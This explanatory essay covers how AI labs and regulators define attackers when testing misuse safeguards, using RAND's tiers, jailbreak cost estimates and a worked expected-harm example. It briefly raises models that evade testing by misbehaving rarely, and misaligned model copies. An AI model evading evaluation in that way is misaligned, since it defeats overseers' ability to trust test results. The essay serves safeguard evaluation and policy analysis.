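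In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that its security standard at the time had to stop. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. But a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. Having few possible thieves makes this less likely but doesn't reduce the harm if it happens.

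Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so it doesn't specify an attacker for the kind of misuse with the most evidence about real attackers. Yet according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), cyber risk was the biggest reason for changes in the company's latest risk assessment.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes attackers mainly by skill and size. Its middle tier covers models that help "novice actors" in biology and chemistry or "small organizations" in hacking. The top tier covers models that help experts or can do the work without people. OpenAI has controls against insiders, such as screening and monitoring staff, but the framework doesn't name states as attackers.

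Both companies also use a baseline of tools from a fixed past date. OpenAI compares the novice with someone who has the tools of 2021, and Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. A new model can therefore cross the threshold even if today's open-weight models offer the same help. This baseline is useful for judging how much AI as a whole has changed what attackers can do, but not how much one more model adds.

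OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) links the adversary to the test more directly. Testers should try to draw out everything the adversary in the threat model could get from the system, including by retraining the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. Once a model reaches the "Critical" level, its safeguards must withstand both malicious actors, "either internal or external", and the model itself, even during development. OpenAI had no such model then, but Astra is now rated Critical for hacking. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

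A company that has named an adversary must still decide how sure it needs to be of stopping it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 version for not specifying how much assurance is enough. It also points out that a model could escape detection in testing by misbehaving only rarely.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its chemical and biological threshold by how much a model helps attackers with low to medium resources. It recommends stronger protection against theft for models that could automate AI research than for models that reach that threshold.

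### What official guidance asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it agree to specify which threat actors their security is meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others they expect. For misuse risks, they also agree to test models with methods that match what realistic misusers could do.

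California also has a binding law that requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement and to provide the public summary called for in the EU code. Although OpenAI chose the attackers in its tiers, it can't simply ignore them now.

NIST, the US standards institute, and the UK's AISI offer only voluntary guidance. The second draft of NIST's guidance on managing misuse risk, published in January 2025, recommends that developers work out who might misuse a model and how. AISI's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards recommend that developers first state what the safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they must stop and what assumptions they rely on. Developers then gather evidence, plan further checks for after release, and explain why all this is enough.

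These documents make it easier to see which adversary a company has chosen, but they leave the adversary's strength largely up to the company. Two developers could follow the same guidance and publish results that aren't comparable, because one tested against a beginner with a week to work and the other against a professional team.

### RAND's five tiers

The best-known scale for an attacker's strength comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which is about stealing models. It describes five tiers by the resources behind a single operation:

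| Tier | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Organised crime group or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state service, ordinary operation | 100 | One year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

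RAND also defines five security levels, each of which should probably stop an attacker of the same tier. Anthropic recommends roughly level four for models that could replace weapons experts. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a copy of Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

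AI blurs the lower tiers because they measure skilled labour by the number of people, and AI supplies that labour without adding people. Suppose a tier-three operation takes ten people four months, or 40 person-months. If AI agents do 85% of the work, the midpoint of Anthropic's estimate of AI's share in the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign, six person-months remain, which one person could complete in half a year. The money needed may also shrink. A long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so a tier-two budget would pay for more than 100 attempts.

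This calculation is generous to the attacker. Anthropic's estimate covers only tactical work, and one person with a model can't always replace ten people, because some of the ten may know things that neither the person nor the model does. The higher tiers also depend on resources that a model can't supply. A state service can recruit an employee of the target, intercept communications and protect its own staff from arrest. The tiers still rank attackers sensibly, but the number of people is becoming a poor way to assign an attacker to a tier. A test based on the tiers should now also state which model the attacker has and how much computing the attacker can buy.

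Testers also need to be careful when they apply the tiers to jailbreaks, because an attacker who types prompts faces different obstacles from a thief. By FAR.AI's method, the fees for a reliable jailbreak of Grok or Gemini are well within an amateur's budget. The estimated minimum for the two best-guarded models is $14,200, which is more than a tier-two attacker has but a tiny fraction of a tier-three budget.

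### Adding up the risk

A tier describes how strong an attacker is, but not how many such attackers exist or how likely they are to attack. To include these, an evaluator can add up the expected harm from each class of attacker:

risk = Σ (N × a × s × H)

N is the number of actors in a class, a is the chance that a given actor makes an attempt in a year, s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and H is the harm if it does. The evaluator multiplies these four values for each class and then adds the results, which is the step Σ stands for.

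Suppose an AI company is considering a filter that would block help with ransomware attacks on hospitals. An attacker's chance of success includes every route, so an attack still counts as a success if the filter blocks the attacker but they succeed with a different model.

| | Lone novices | Groups using resold access | State services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1,000,000 | 500 | 10 |
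| Chance of an attempt in a year | 0.1% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected attempts | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Chance of success without the filter | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of success with the filter | 0.1% | 15% | 49% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $5 million | $500 million |
| Expected harm without the filter | $2 million | $100 million | $250 million |
| Expected harm with the filter | $0.2 million | $75 million | $245 million |
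| Harm prevented | $1.8 million | $25 million | $5 million |

A test with novices would show that the filter prevents 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. But total expected harm falls by only 9%, from $352 million to about $320 million, because novices caused very little of that harm.

State services cause about three-quarters of the harm that remains, mainly because each success is so damaging. The least certain input is how often they would try. Testers can estimate the chance of success by experiment, but states keep their plans secret, and there have been too few past attacks to estimate how often future ones will come. If the chance that a state service attacks in a given year could be from 1% to 50%, the total harm with the filter could be from about $100 million to $1.3 billion. Because the inputs are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the risk from that class,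 so the input that could be wrong by the largest factor adds the most uncertainty.

However, the least certain input may not affect the decision. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* assumes that defenders pay for a defence only if it costs less than the losses it is likely to prevent. Suppose the filter costs $20 million a year, including the trouble it causes honest users. It prevents about $32 million of harm, so it is worth having. That conclusion holds across the whole range for state attacks, and would hold even if the filter did nothing against novices.

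Whether the filter is worth its cost depends heavily on the groups with resold access. If it lowered their chance of success only from 20% to 19%, it would prevent about $12 million of harm in total, which wouldn't justify the cost. The company should therefore test the filter against such a group that has several accounts and can try other models, even though states are more dangerous and novices are easier to recruit for a trial.

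A different decision would need a different adversary. Suppose the company could instead pay for security that would cut the state services' chance of success by ten percentage points. On the figures above, this would prevent $50 million of harm a year, but the estimate runs from $5 million to $250 million across the range of possible attack rates. No test of the security could narrow that range. The company would need intelligence from governments, or it could assume that an attack will come and decide how much protection it can afford. A worst-case assumption is most useful in cases like this, where the decision depends on an unknown that testing can't supply.

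The sum treats a rare catastrophe as equal to many small losses with the same expected harm, although a hospital system might recover from the small losses and not from the catastrophe. It also assumes that attackers act separately, but a skilled group could sell its jailbreak to thousands of novices and raise all their chances of success at once. The assumption is even less realistic for copies of a misaligned model, which share the same weights and may all fail in the same way.

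### Pass marks, prices and risk estimates

Testers can report a result as a pass or fail, as the cost or time needed to break a safeguard, or as an estimate of risk for each class of attacker. The choice affects how readers can use the result.

A pass-or-fail result suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model or whether a government should buy it. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum pass-or-fail standard alongside their prices. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of a set of common jailbreaks reliably gets dangerous help. They say a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, because other companies already use defences that would have prevented the failure, but that passing doesn't guarantee a model is secure.

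That is a sensible use of a pass mark, but readers can easily take a pass to mean "safe". The result also depends on the cut-off testers choose. With FAR.AI's cut-off of 75%, a jailbreak that worked on 74% of requests wouldn't count as universal, though it would be almost as useful to a criminal as one that worked on 75%. A pass against a much stronger adversary would be more reassuring, but we could then infer little about ordinary criminals from a failure.

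The cost or time needed to break a safeguard is a better measure for comparing two versions of a product and deciding what to improve next. It can show progress even when every version eventually fails, as when the time needed in AISI's jailbreak tests rose from minutes to hours. A price can also help predict which profit-seeking attackers will give up, but it doesn't measure how many people can pay it or would want to. Prices also go out of date quickly, because once someone publishes the method, the next attacker pays almost nothing.

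An estimate of risk by class of attacker is the only one of these that can directly support a decision about whether a model's benefits justify its dangers. Anthropic promises to make this comparison in its risk reports, after assessing how much of each threat remains despite its safeguards. Such an estimate can also show where more protection would help most. Its weakness is that multiplying a guess about how many people want to attack by a measured success rate makes the guess look as solid as the measurement. Evaluators should give a range for each input and say which ones they measured.

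Verbal ratings avoid false precision but leave out too much. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, but readers can't tell from the two ratings alone whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says Anthropic's risk report treats misalignment more formally than biological weapons or automated research.

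OpenAI wants to move towards safety cases, which set out the evidence and reasoning behind a claim that a system is safe enough. A safety case could use each of the three kinds of result to support the part of the argument it suits. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aviation or nuclear power.

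Any of these results can also miss an attacker nobody thought to include. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't run on the systems it used to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the novice attackers the filters were designed for. A contractor who wanted dangerous help didn't need a jailbreak, so a jailbreak test of the public product could have given a perfect score throughout those eleven months without detecting this risk.
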